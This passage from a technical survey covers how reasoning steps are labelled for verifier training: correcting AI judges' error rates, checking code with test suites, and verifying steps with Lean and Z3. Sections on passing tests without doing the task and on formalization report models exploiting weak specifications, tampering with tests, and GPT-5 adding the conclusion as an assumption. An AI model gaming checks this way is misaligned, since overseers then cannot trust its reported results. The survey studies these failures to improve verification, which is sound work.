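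Planted errors may also differ from those that models make by themselves, as Pandit and colleagues object. Scores for two verifiers with 7 billion parameters suggest that this matters. Skywork's scored 65.1 and Qwen's 65.5 on PRMBench, but on the natural errors in the MATH part of ProcessBench they scored 53.6 and 77.6. PRM800K also uses MATH problems, so problem difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference. Redundancy doesn't explain it either, since the two were within three points of each other on PRMBench's tests of soundness. The benchmarks use different metrics, but a near-tie on one and a 24-point gap on the other are reasons for caution in choosing a verifier from planted errors alone.

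Other benchmarks rely on models in similar ways. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) describes its annotation as fully automated. For *MPBench* (2025), which includes problems with images, three people checked 300 cases and agreed more than 95% of the time. They judged whether each planted error was plausible and of the intended type, which is easier than finding an error without being told where it is.

### Working back from the judge's score

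If someone has measured a judge's two error rates, the true share is the only unknown in the equation for the observed share. Collecting the terms that contain it gives:

observed share = true share × (acceptance rate + catch rate − 1) + 1 − catch rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + catch rate − 1) / (acceptance rate + catch rate − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. For GPT-4.1 on Hard2Verify, it gives

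(0.9306 + 0.1410 − 1) / (0.9824 + 0.1410 − 1) = 0.0716 / 0.1234 ≈ 0.58

This necessarily matches the human labels, because the error rates come from the same steps. On new steps, the rates would be estimates, and small errors in them would change the result a lot. A catch rate of 15.1% instead of 14.1% would raise the result to 61%, and 13.1% would lower it to 54%. In general, one point of error in the catch rate moves the result by (1 − true share)/J points, which is about 3.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.6 for GPT-5.

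Measuring the catch rate that precisely is hard. Hard2Verify has 780 wrong steps, enough to measure GPT-4.1's catch rate to within about 2.4 points either way. The corrected estimate of the true share for a new set of steps would then be uncertain by about 9 points either way. If people instead of the judge labelled 1,860 of the new steps, as many as Hard2Verify contains, the uncertainty would be about 2 points.

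The formula can also give impossible results. If GPT-4.1 accepted only 85% of some new steps, the corrected share would be −7%, a sign that the old error rates don't apply. But outdated error rates can also give a plausible result. In the example of circular training, the judge's catch rate fell from 50% to zero, yet the formula with the old rates leaves the final score of 100% unchanged. Anyone who trains against a judge therefore has to measure its error rates again on the trained model's steps.

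### Using a small human-labelled sample

In practice, people label a random sample of the steps, and the judge labels every step. One of several ways to combine the two sets of labels is to estimate the acceptance and catch rates from the sample and put them into the formula.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in their example accepts 90% of correct answers and catches 70% of wrong ones. But it accepts only 30% of the answers overall, which is the share it would accept if all of them were wrong. Their variance formula implies that if a third of the answers were correct, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide, and a 10-point interval would require nearly 900.

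They also worked out when this method beats using only a sample labelled by people. If the acceptance and catch rates are equal, both must be above about 85%, even when the judge can label unlimited data for free. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Prediction-powered inference uses the sample differently. It takes the judge's score on all the steps and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the sample:

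estimate = judge's share on all steps + (people's share on sample − judge's share on sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 93% of all steps. On the sample, it accepts 92% and people accept 57%. The estimate is 93 + (57 − 92) = 58%. A later version, PPI++, rearranges this and adds a weight, λ:

estimate = people's share on sample + λ × (judge's share on all steps − judge's share on sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a nearly useless judge does little harm.

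The table shows roughly how many steps people need to label to get a 95% interval 10 points wide. I calculated the numbers from the methods' variance formulas, assuming that 58% of the steps are correct, that the judges have the same error rates as on Hard2Verify, and that they can label as many further steps as needed.

| Method | With GPT-4.1 as judge | With GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 370 | 370 |
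| Correction formula | 6,100 | 290 |
| PPI++ | 350 | 160 |

GPT-4.1 saves almost no human work even with the better method, while GPT-5 saves more than half. The actual number of human labels needed would be higher for both, because the calculation treats steps as independent, but steps from the same solution are often right or wrong together. This is especially true under a rule that counts every step derived from an error as wrong.

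A third method estimates the true share and both error rates together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the human-labelled cases into four groups, according to the person's verdict and the judge's, and counts the cases in each. It counts the remaining cases by the judge's verdict alone, since they have no human label. It then uses maximum likelihood estimation to find the values of the share and the two error rates that make all of these counts most probable.

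With few human labels, this can produce implausible error rates, so the researchers restrict each rate to a range. The range is a 75% credible interval, meaning the rate has a 75% probability of lying inside it given the human sample. If the sample contains 100 wrong steps and the judge catches 14 of them, the catch rate must lie between about 11% and 19%. The true rate will sometimes be outside the range, which biases the result a little, but the estimates vary less from sample to sample.

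The constrained method had up to about 9% less squared error than PPI++ and similar methods. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the method needs up to about 9% fewer labels for the same accuracy, or around 145 instead of 160 in the table's GPT-5 example. Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels. Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, so its benefit for reasoning steps is unknown.

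### Choosing the sample

All three methods work best when the sample comes from the same material as the score. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is especially sensitive to this. Their judge has rates of 90% and 70%. If half of the new answers are correct, but 75% were correct in the older set that people labelled, the original version of prediction-powered inference would estimate the new share at 60%. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the correction formula would still give 50%, because it takes only those rates from the older set.

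Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a judge's error rates. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of the instruction moved a judge's F1 score on ProcessBench by as much as 3 to 4 points. People should therefore label the sample for the exact prompt and model that will produce the score. The labels used to choose the prompt shouldn't also be used to measure its accuracy, since the chosen prompt may have done well on them by chance.

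*BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) used separate sets of human-labelled examples to choose a judge and to check it. The judge labelled behaviours such as overthinking in models' reasoning about social groups. Two people labelled about 100 pieces of reasoning. The researchers used 21 to choose the judge and prompt and kept 86 for the final check. They dropped two kinds of label with poor agreement (Cohen's kappa below 0.3) before the judge labelled about 251,000 pieces.

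A sample of this size can show that a judge is unusable, but it is too small for an accurate correction. If a behaviour appears in 20 of the 86 pieces and the judge finds it in 16 of those, the judge's catch rate is 80%, give or take about 18 points.

### When the judge treats the compared models differently

The correction can make a comparison between models worse if the judge catches their errors at different rates. In the example of models A and B, the judge caught 60% of A's errors and 40% of B's. Its catch rate measured on a mixture of both models' steps would be about 50%. With that rate, the formula would put A at 57% and B at 69%, although the true shares of correct steps are 65% and 60%. The formula subtracts the same amount from both observed scores and divides by J, which is 0.45 here, so B's false lead grows from 5 points to 12.

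*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real models, comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals and Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17 to −8) | −4.6 (−8 to −2) |
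| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −8.9 (−16 to −3) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | −0.9 (−8 to +6) |

In biology, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made a wrong result much worse, and the interval made it look certain. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but not its size. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also underrated Gemma 3, so one can't assume a judge will favour its own family.

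Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing them is safe because, in mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero and the shared correction still favoured the wrong model. When J is low, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better result.

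Each model therefore needs its own human-labelled sample, and the difference between their scores carries the uncertainty of both. With PPI++ and a judge as good as GPT-5, a 10-point interval for the difference would require about 330 labelled steps per model, compared with 160 for a single model's score. Testing both models on the same problems can reduce this number, because some of the variation cancels out.

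## Checking steps by running code against tests

Long before language models existed, programmers used tests to check code without reading it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, and a test suite is a collection of tests. For a program that counts the days from one date to another, a test might use 28 February and 1 March 2024 as input, with 2 as the expected output because 2024 is a leap year.

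The verdict comes from running the code, so confident comments, neat formatting and a famous author don't affect it. Anyone can repeat the check and get the same result if they use the same software versions and nothing in the tests is random. Tests also accept unusual solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches (changes to existing code). Of these, 45 differed from the developers' own patches, and some changed a different part of the program.

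Someone still has to choose the inputs and expected outputs, and the result applies only to those cases. A test can run a faulty line without checking what the line produces. The software that runs the tests can also fail, for example by counting a skipped test as a pass. Wu and colleagues describe an early case in which researchers were repairing the PHP interpreter, and the repaired interpreter was part of the software that judged its own tests.

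For step labels there is a further difficulty. A test suite checks a finished program, and half a program usually doesn't run.

### From a finished program to its steps

The most direct solution is to give every step its own tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) does this for coding agents, models that read, edit and run code on their own. Each stage of a long project, such as a new feature or a version upgrade, has separate tests, and in most stages some tests also check that earlier features still work. The agent gets 1 point for a stage if all its tests pass and 0 otherwise. These stages are far larger than a paragraph of reasoning, and someone has to write tests for each.

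Researchers can also run the same test suite after every edit and record which results changed. Or they can use rollout labels, checking each rollout against the tests instead of a known answer.

A small invented bug fix shows how the last two methods can disagree. The program that counts days fails two tests, one on leap years and one on time zones, and passes 30 others. An agent makes three edits:

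1. It corrects the leap-year rule.
2. It adds a time-zone setting to a shared function, which breaks three tests because other parts of the program still call the function the old way.
3. It updates those parts.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, score the state of a program like this:

score = share of failing tests now fixed − 0.1 if any other test broke − 0.5 × share of other tests broken

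An edit's label is the change in this score. The last column of the table gives made-up results for eight attempts to finish the fix from each point.

| State | Failing tests fixed | Other tests broken | Score | Change | Completions that pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 of 2 | 0 of 30 | 0 | – | 4 of 8 |
| After edit 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 30 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 5 of 8 |
| After edit 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 7 of 8 |
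| After edit 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 30 | 1.00 | +0.65 | 8 of 8 |

Edit 2 is a sound step, but the program stays broken until edit 3 follows. Edit 2 therefore gets a negative label from the change in test results and a positive one from the completions. Separate tests for each edit wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, because edit 2 has no visible effect by itself.

Cui and colleagues lessen this problem by also giving each step 20% of each later change, reduced by a further 10% for each step of distance. If the three edits are consecutive, edit 2 gets −0.15 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.65, or about −0.03, which is still negative but negligible.

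Completions handle edit 2 better but take far more compute. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls them impractical for agents that work over many steps. In one of Cui and colleagues' training runs, attempts averaged about 47 turns, so running eight completions from every turn would mean generating nearly 400 partial attempts to label a single full one.

### Verifiers trained on test results

Early work on code treated each line as a step. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) trained a verifier to score each line and used those scores alongside the tests in reinforcement learning.

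Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tie a test result to a single line of code. They start from a correct program, have a model rewrite one line, and run the whole program. The rewrite changes either what the line does or only how it is written. Since the other lines are known to work together, a failure points to the rewritten line. The drawback is that the errors are planted, as they are in PRMBench.

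Treating every line as a step also produces many steps, most of them trivial. In *DreamPRM-Code*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2025) treat whole functions as steps instead. They prompt the solver model to write the main function first and the helper functions after it, each with a short description. The main function can't run until its helpers exist, so they use completions of unfinished programs to label them.

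They then correct these labels using the test results of finished programs, which they consider much more reliable. They train the verifier on the current labels, check how well it predicts which finished programs pass, and adjust the labels to improve the prediction.

On 131 recent competition problems, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 77.1% on its own and 80.9% when the verifier picked among several of its programs. A verifier that scored only whole programs reached 79.4%, two problems fewer, and one trained without the label correction reached 80.2%, one problem fewer. A one-problem difference is little evidence that the correction helps. A larger comparison in *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the method as a whole. Across 454 problems and four other solver models, the function-based verifier beat the whole-program one every time, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

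Steps can also be the plans that a model writes before any code. *CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) labels each plan with the average share of tests passed by the programs written from it. In the paper's example, one plan leads to three programs that pass 52%, 0% and 10% of the tests, so its label is 0.21. This method rewards a plan that nearly works, which is useful when the next stage is to repair the program. It is less suitable for labelling correctness, since a program that passes 90% of its tests is still wrong.

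Li and colleagues first trained a verifier the usual way, on only the problem and the thoughts. It chose among finished programs no better than random. They then also gave the verifier the code and the code's results on some of the tests. With GPT-4o-mini as the solver and up to 16 programs per problem, the programs chosen by the new verifier solved 54 of 100 introductory problems, 52 of 100 at interview level and 23 of 100 at competition level. Those chosen by Skywork-PRM-7B, a general step verifier, solved 38, 35 and 17.

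The comparison is uneven because Skywork's verifier was given no test results. Ordinary models that Li and colleagues prompted to score thoughts also did clearly better when given the results. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from reading the test results, whichever model reads them. Because CodePRM needs those results, it can't score an unfinished program, which is what step verifiers are normally used for. Once the tests have run, it is good at working out which thought led to a failure.

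*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) also found that scores based on running complete programs guided a model better than scores for single lines. It attributes the difference to how little information an incomplete program gives a scorer.

### Rewarding an agent's edits

Coding agents make the problem easier in one respect, because they usually edit software that already runs. The standard benchmark for them is SWE-bench, which uses real problem reports from public software projects. The agent gets a report and the project's code, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes tests from the project. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI selected for quality.

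*SWE-Shepherd* (2026) trains a verifier on records of agents attempting such tasks. Cui and colleagues use the test results directly, without a verifier. Whenever the agent changes the code, their system repeats the change in a separate copy of the project and runs the tests there. It rewards the agent for the change in the test score, on top of the usual reward for solving the task. It also gives a small reward for opening the files that the known solution changes.

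| Reward in training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| Final result only | 58.2% | 33.9% |
| Final result and a model's scores for the agent's work | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| Final result, tests after every edit, and files opened | 63.8% | 39.3% |

The last method scored 60.7% on the Verified tasks without the test component, so running the tests after each edit added about three percentage points. Giving the test component too much weight made the agent perform worse. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong step rewards discourage exploration, which fits the example above, where a necessary edit temporarily breaks the code.

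Labelling delayed each attempt by only about two seconds, because the tests ran on idle processors while the agent was writing. A test run took 7.3 seconds on average, plus 1.8 seconds to repeat the edit, and there were about four runs per attempt. Rewarding changes in test results also stops an agent from gaining reward by breaking a test and then repairing it, since it loses and regains the same amount.

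The experiment can't show whether the additional solutions were correct, since tests supplied both the reward and the final score.

### Judges that run code to check mathematics

A mathematical solution has no test suite, but a judge can write a small program to check a step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained a judge to do this. For every step, it writes an analysis and then a Python script. The system runs the script and returns the output to the judge, which then judges the step with a yes or no. For the false rule in the cos 568° solution, a script could make the same comparison of cos 30° with cos 150° that QwQ-32B-Preview made in writing.

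The training data came from 7,500 problems in the MATH collection. Zhao, Liu and colleagues made rollout labels with 32 to 128 completions per step, using more for problems that were hard for the solver model. They turned the success rates into verdicts with the same ratio rule as StepWiser and a threshold of 0.8. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the analyses and scripts and gave its own verdicts. Consensus filtering then removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 examples.

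The resulting judge, with 7 billion parameters, reached a balanced F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench in a single run and 80.5 when the researchers combined eight runs. Qwen's verifier with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3. To find out what the scripts contributed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues switched off parts of the judge:

| What the judge does before its verdict | Balanced F1, eight runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (trained separately) | 60.0 |
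| Writes a script that nobody runs | 61.5 |
| Writes a script and sees the output | 66.5 |
| Writes an analysis | 79.3 |
| Writes an analysis and a script that nobody runs | 79.9 |
| Writes an analysis and a script, and sees the output | 80.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the written analysis. Seeing the script's output adds 5 points for a judge that writes no analysis, but only 0.6 for one that does. Perhaps a judge that reasons carefully already finds most of the errors a short calculation would reveal.

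The judge decides what such a script computes, so an error the judge hasn't thought of will probably not show up in the output. A calculation can refute a general claim but cannot prove one. The false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) is true at 90°, so a script that tried only that angle would support it. A judge relying on a script that tried a few values could also repeat the mistake from Hard2Verify of treating expressions that are equal at one point as equal everywhere.

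### Wrong programs that pass, and right ones that fail

Test suites have the same limit. In 2023 the EvalPlus project enlarged the test suites for HumanEval and MBPP, two popular collections of short programming problems, because the original tests were too weak. MBPP has only three tests per problem. Ye and colleagues found that some lines they deliberately broke still passed all three, which would have put wrong labels into their training data.

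Real software has many more tests, but a benchmark may not run the ones that matter. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that other test files check. The paper compares how the generated patch and the developers' patch behave on new inputs. In one case from SymPy, an algebra library, a generated patch passed the benchmark's tests but, on a new input, didn't raise an error that the developers' patch correctly raised.

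*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in these suites. Some tests never run the code that a patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that only looks right. To fix the first weakness, Wu and colleagues trace which code the patch can influence and write tests that run it. To fix the second, they create plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then write tests that reject them. They report that the strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

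*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher figure. For every patch that passed all the tests in SWE-bench Verified, an adversarial auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail but the developers' patch would pass. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of the patches.

Neither percentage is an exact error rate. The auditor can miss errors, which makes the figure too low. When the problem report leaves the behaviour open, the auditor can also count a harmless difference as an error, which makes the figure too high. Still, two separate efforts suggest that roughly a fifth or a quarter of passing patches were wrong. That is a higher share than on Hard2Verify, where 14% of the steps GPT-5 accepted were wrong. The material is too different for a direct comparison, but a test suite isn't automatically more trustworthy than a good judge. Wrong patches that pass also matter more as scores rise.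 Cui and colleagues list a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves few failures to learn from, while the wrong patches among the passes go undetected.

Adding tests increases the risk that a suite rejects correct work. A test may require a particular error message or function name that the problem report never mentioned. Wu and colleagues note that 53 of the 500 tasks in the SWE-ABS work had added tests that were too specific in this way. OpenAI reviewed 138 of the tasks and also found tests that reject working solutions. A step label based on such a test penalizes an agent for solving the problem differently from the developers.

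Sampling many solutions makes weak tests more dangerous. Wu and colleagues describe a study of older repair programs, which searched through huge numbers of candidate patches. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the programs stopped at an early passing patch, searching a larger space produced fewer correct repairs. The ratio is surely better for current language models, but sampling until something passes still raises the chance of finding a wrong solution that the tests miss.

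### Passing the tests without doing the task

Reinforcement learning trains models to exploit gaps in the tests, as well as errors that a judge misses. A program can return the expected outputs for the known inputs without computing them. An agent with enough access can change the tests or the software that runs them.

The 2025 benchmark ImpossibleBench is designed to expose models that cheat on tests. Its tests contradict the written task, so a model can pass only by ignoring the task or tampering with the tests.

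*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets a written specification. Over the first training run, the share of reward earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had been exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models retry after seeing the checker's feedback, and the pass rate then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The checker is stricter than any test suite because it covers every possible input. It still failed to catch these programs because the specifications left out some of the intended requirements, and a list of tests leaves out even more.

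Developers can make cheating harder by keeping the tests away from the agent. In *Multi-step SWE*, the tests run in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files, so the agent gains nothing by changing the tests in its working folder. Wu and colleagues also recommend holding back some tests until the agent has chosen its final patch. An agent that can see a test's results may fit its code to that test, even if it never sees the test itself. The case for holding back tests is stronger when developers reward the agent after every edit, because the agent then gets many more results than it would from a single check at the end.

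### Tests written by models

Good tests take time to write, so researchers increasingly have language models write them. Ye and colleagues did this for MBPP, whose existing tests covered too little. But a model that misunderstands a task can write the same misunderstanding into its tests.

Suppose a task asks for the number of days "between" two dates, and a model interprets this as excluding both dates. For 28 February and 1 March 2024, its answer would be 1, but the task's author wanted 2. If the model writes both the program and the test, the program passes. More tests from the model won't help if they rest on the same interpretation. Wu and colleagues warn about such shared interpretations, so they recommend recording who or what wrote each test and what it was based on.

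For step labels, a wrong test is worse than an unreliable judge because it gives the same wrong verdict every time, which makes the error systematic. A judge that misreads a task only in some runs will at least give inconsistent verdicts.

One common safeguard is to require that a new test fail on the old program and pass on a known correct solution. This filters out many bad tests, including the one with the wrong count of days, but it can't be used for a new task that has no known correct solution. A test that meets both conditions may still cover only one example of what the task demands.

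Some researchers have started to check the reasoning that goes into the tests. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) treats writing a test as a reasoning problem, since the model has to understand the program, pick a revealing input and work out the correct output. The paper trains a verifier to judge these steps, and the verifier's verdicts match human-checked labels 77% of the time. Tests used to avoid relying on a fallible judge of steps may therefore still depend on one.

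### What a judge can add, and where there are no tests

| | Test suite | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Can catch | Wrong behaviour on the inputs tried, however convincing the code looks | Wrong logic on inputs nobody tried, useless steps, code written only to fit the tests |
| Tends to miss | Anything the tests don't check | Errors that look plausible |
| Cost | Writing the tests, then seconds of computing per run | A model call for each solution or step |
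| Requires | A program that runs and an agreed result | Only the text |

Tests and model judges have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them, and Li and colleagues' results suggest giving the judge the test results to read. But the judge may be biased if it also sees how the attempt ended. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 attempts by agents to find the right file in 12 software projects. They estimated each step's real contribution by replaying attempts with changes. Judges that saw the complete record were systematically biased, and tended to credit steps for looking relevant to the task rather than for helping to solve it. Running the tests after each edit avoids this bias, because each result is fixed before anyone knows how the attempt ends.

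Some code has no usable tests. For these cases, *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) uses a reward of 0 if the repaired program doesn't compile, 0.5 if it compiles but behaves differently from the known repair, and 1 if it compiles and does the same thing as the known repair. A strong model scores the individual steps after reading the whole attempt, an arrangement that He and colleagues found to be biased.

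Tasks outside programming usually have no tests. Yang and colleagues mention creative writing and open-ended questions, where several results may be good. Even tasks with a clear outcome can be hard to test automatically. For agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, for example to edit a photo or fill in a form, someone has to write a separate check for each task, and only a small number of tasks have one.

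*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges fill this gap. The team collected 1,019 attempts by such agents, had three people label each one, and tested 27 models as judges. The judges' most common error was to accept an agent's claim of success when it had failed. On the hardest 284 attempts, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%, about what guessing would achieve if successes and failures were equally common. The few judges that did well on the whole set, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cost too much for the millions of verdicts that training requires. The team also trained smaller judges that perform nearly as well at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

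## Checking steps with proof assistants and logic solvers

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof covers every case, and software can check it one inference at a time. But most reasoning is in ordinary language, so someone has to translate it first, and the software can't check whether the translation is right.

### What the software checks

Z3 is a logic solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas all true at once. To check whether a conclusion follows from some premises, one gives Z3 the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no values make them all true, the conclusion follows.

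*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the goal is to prove C from three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. Suppose a model first derives B from A and "A implies B". The solver Z3 finds no case where both are true and B is false, so the step is correct. The model then derives C from B and "A implies B". Z3 finds a counterexample in which B is true and C is false, so this step is incorrect. C does follow from the original premises, but the step cites the wrong one. A lenient judge might well supply "B implies C" and accept the step.

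The proof assistants Isabelle and Lean handle far more mathematics than Z3, but someone usually has to write the proof. A Lean proof is a series of short commands called tactics, many of which cite theorems from a large shared library, Mathlib. For example, a proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t can use four tactics. The first states that (t − 1)² is at least 0, the second expands the square, the third substitutes the result, and the fourth rearranges the terms. If the expansion were wrong, Lean would report an error at the second tactic.

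With rare exceptions, a formal step that Lean accepts follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, whoever wrote it. In a July 2026 release note, Lean (2026) reports fixing a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel, the core that checks proofs, accept any statement as a theorem. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying that someone had used the bug to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. A model that is only trying to prove a theorem is very unlikely to find such a bug by accident, but the risk is greater with reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever passes the check.

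A more ordinary loophole is the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim for now without proof. Anyone using Lean to label steps has to search the proofs for it.

### How a translation goes wrong

The solution to the cos 568° problem uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). If a model translates this into Lean as cos θ = −cos(180° − θ), correcting the sign without comment, Lean accepts the formal version because it is true, and the false step is labelled "correct". A poor translation can also make Lean reject a sound step.

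Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often valid Lean has the wrong meaning. They had a GPT-5.2 agent translate 227 statements from university textbooks, using Lean's error messages to fix its attempts. The agent produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two judges from different companies both accepted translations of only 57.7% of the statements as faithful. People reviewed all 67 rejected translations and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so nearly a quarter of the statements had been translated into valid Lean with the wrong meaning. The error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in valid translations, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the check for faithfulness.

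Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the single-attempt translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations found real errors in only 4. Opus 5.5 did part of that review, so it was partly checking its own work. However, Lean proved that nine pairs of translations were equivalent despite their different grades, which supports the view that the judge was often wrong.

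Translation errors also affect training. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a solver for its most common answer only when a system could translate that answer into Lean and prove it. This system was less lenient than a judge. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for the judge, and it accepted 88.0% of the right answers, compared with 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the Lean system's errors to the stages before the proof check.

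A model can also change the problem to make a proof succeed. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. It found no systematic cheating when the models wrote the translation and the proof together; they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

The researchers then separated the two tasks and told the models not to change the translation during the proof. GPT-5 still added assumptions in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of these, the added assumption was the conclusion itself. Comparing the translations before and after the proof reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated premises at the start, so there was no change to detect. In one problem, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge checking the translations missed the error.

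*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) looks for such errors by having a model translate a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On rules from two Texas legal codes, those that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as those that passed. A consistent mistake can still pass the check. If "a design by Max" becomes "a design Max adores" in the first translation, both logical versions will probably contain that error.

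The formal statement can also be too weak to express the task. In Tan's experiments with Dafny, one programming task required only a non-negative answer, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another task's specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how faithful, revealing and difficult the specifications were, and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. The same weakness could affect step labels. If a step claims that a sequence converges but the formal version states only that it is bounded, Lean may accept a proof that doesn't establish convergence.

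### Labelling formal reasoning and hoping it transfers

The most direct way to label an ordinary solution is to translate it one step at a time. *VeriCoT* (2025) turns each step into a logical formula and uses Z3 to check whether it follows from what came before. It labels a step "untranslatable" if the step can't be expressed in the part of logic it supports.

If a model writes its proofs in Lean from the start, the steps don't need to be translated. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model this way, rewarding individual tactics as well as finished proofs. But the model learns to write Lean, and most step labels are for reasoning in ordinary language.

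Kamoi and colleagues' method, FoVer, trains a verifier on labelled steps of formal reasoning. They then test whether it can also judge reasoning in ordinary language. Their training set has 40,000 steps written by two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Z3 labelled the half that came from logic problems, and Isabelle labelled the other half, which came from formal proofs about school-level word problems. In each half, 50% of the steps are wrong, so a verifier can't do well in training by accepting everything. Labelling needs no further model calls once the solutions are written.

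Training raised the verifiers' average AUROC on ProcessBench from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama and from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen, counting only steps up to the first error in each solution. AUROC is the percentage chance that a verifier scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gets 50. The gains are good evidence that the training transfers to ordinary prose solutions, since the training data contained none.

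The gains were smaller when the verifiers had to pick the best of seven solutions. On four mathematics tests, training raised the average from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen. On three tests of sorting words and tracking times and objects, which are further from the training tasks, the average rose from 74.0% to 80.0% for Llama but only from 69.7% to 70.7% for Qwen. On these less familiar tasks, Kamoi and colleagues' verifiers did about as well as verifiers trained on human and rollout labels, or better. The other verifiers had learned from different data, so the result doesn't show that formal labels are better for the same steps.

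Formal training can also make a verifier too strict. One solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 while calculating a whole number. Llama gave this step a score of 1.00 before training and 0.68 after.

### LeanPRM, step by step

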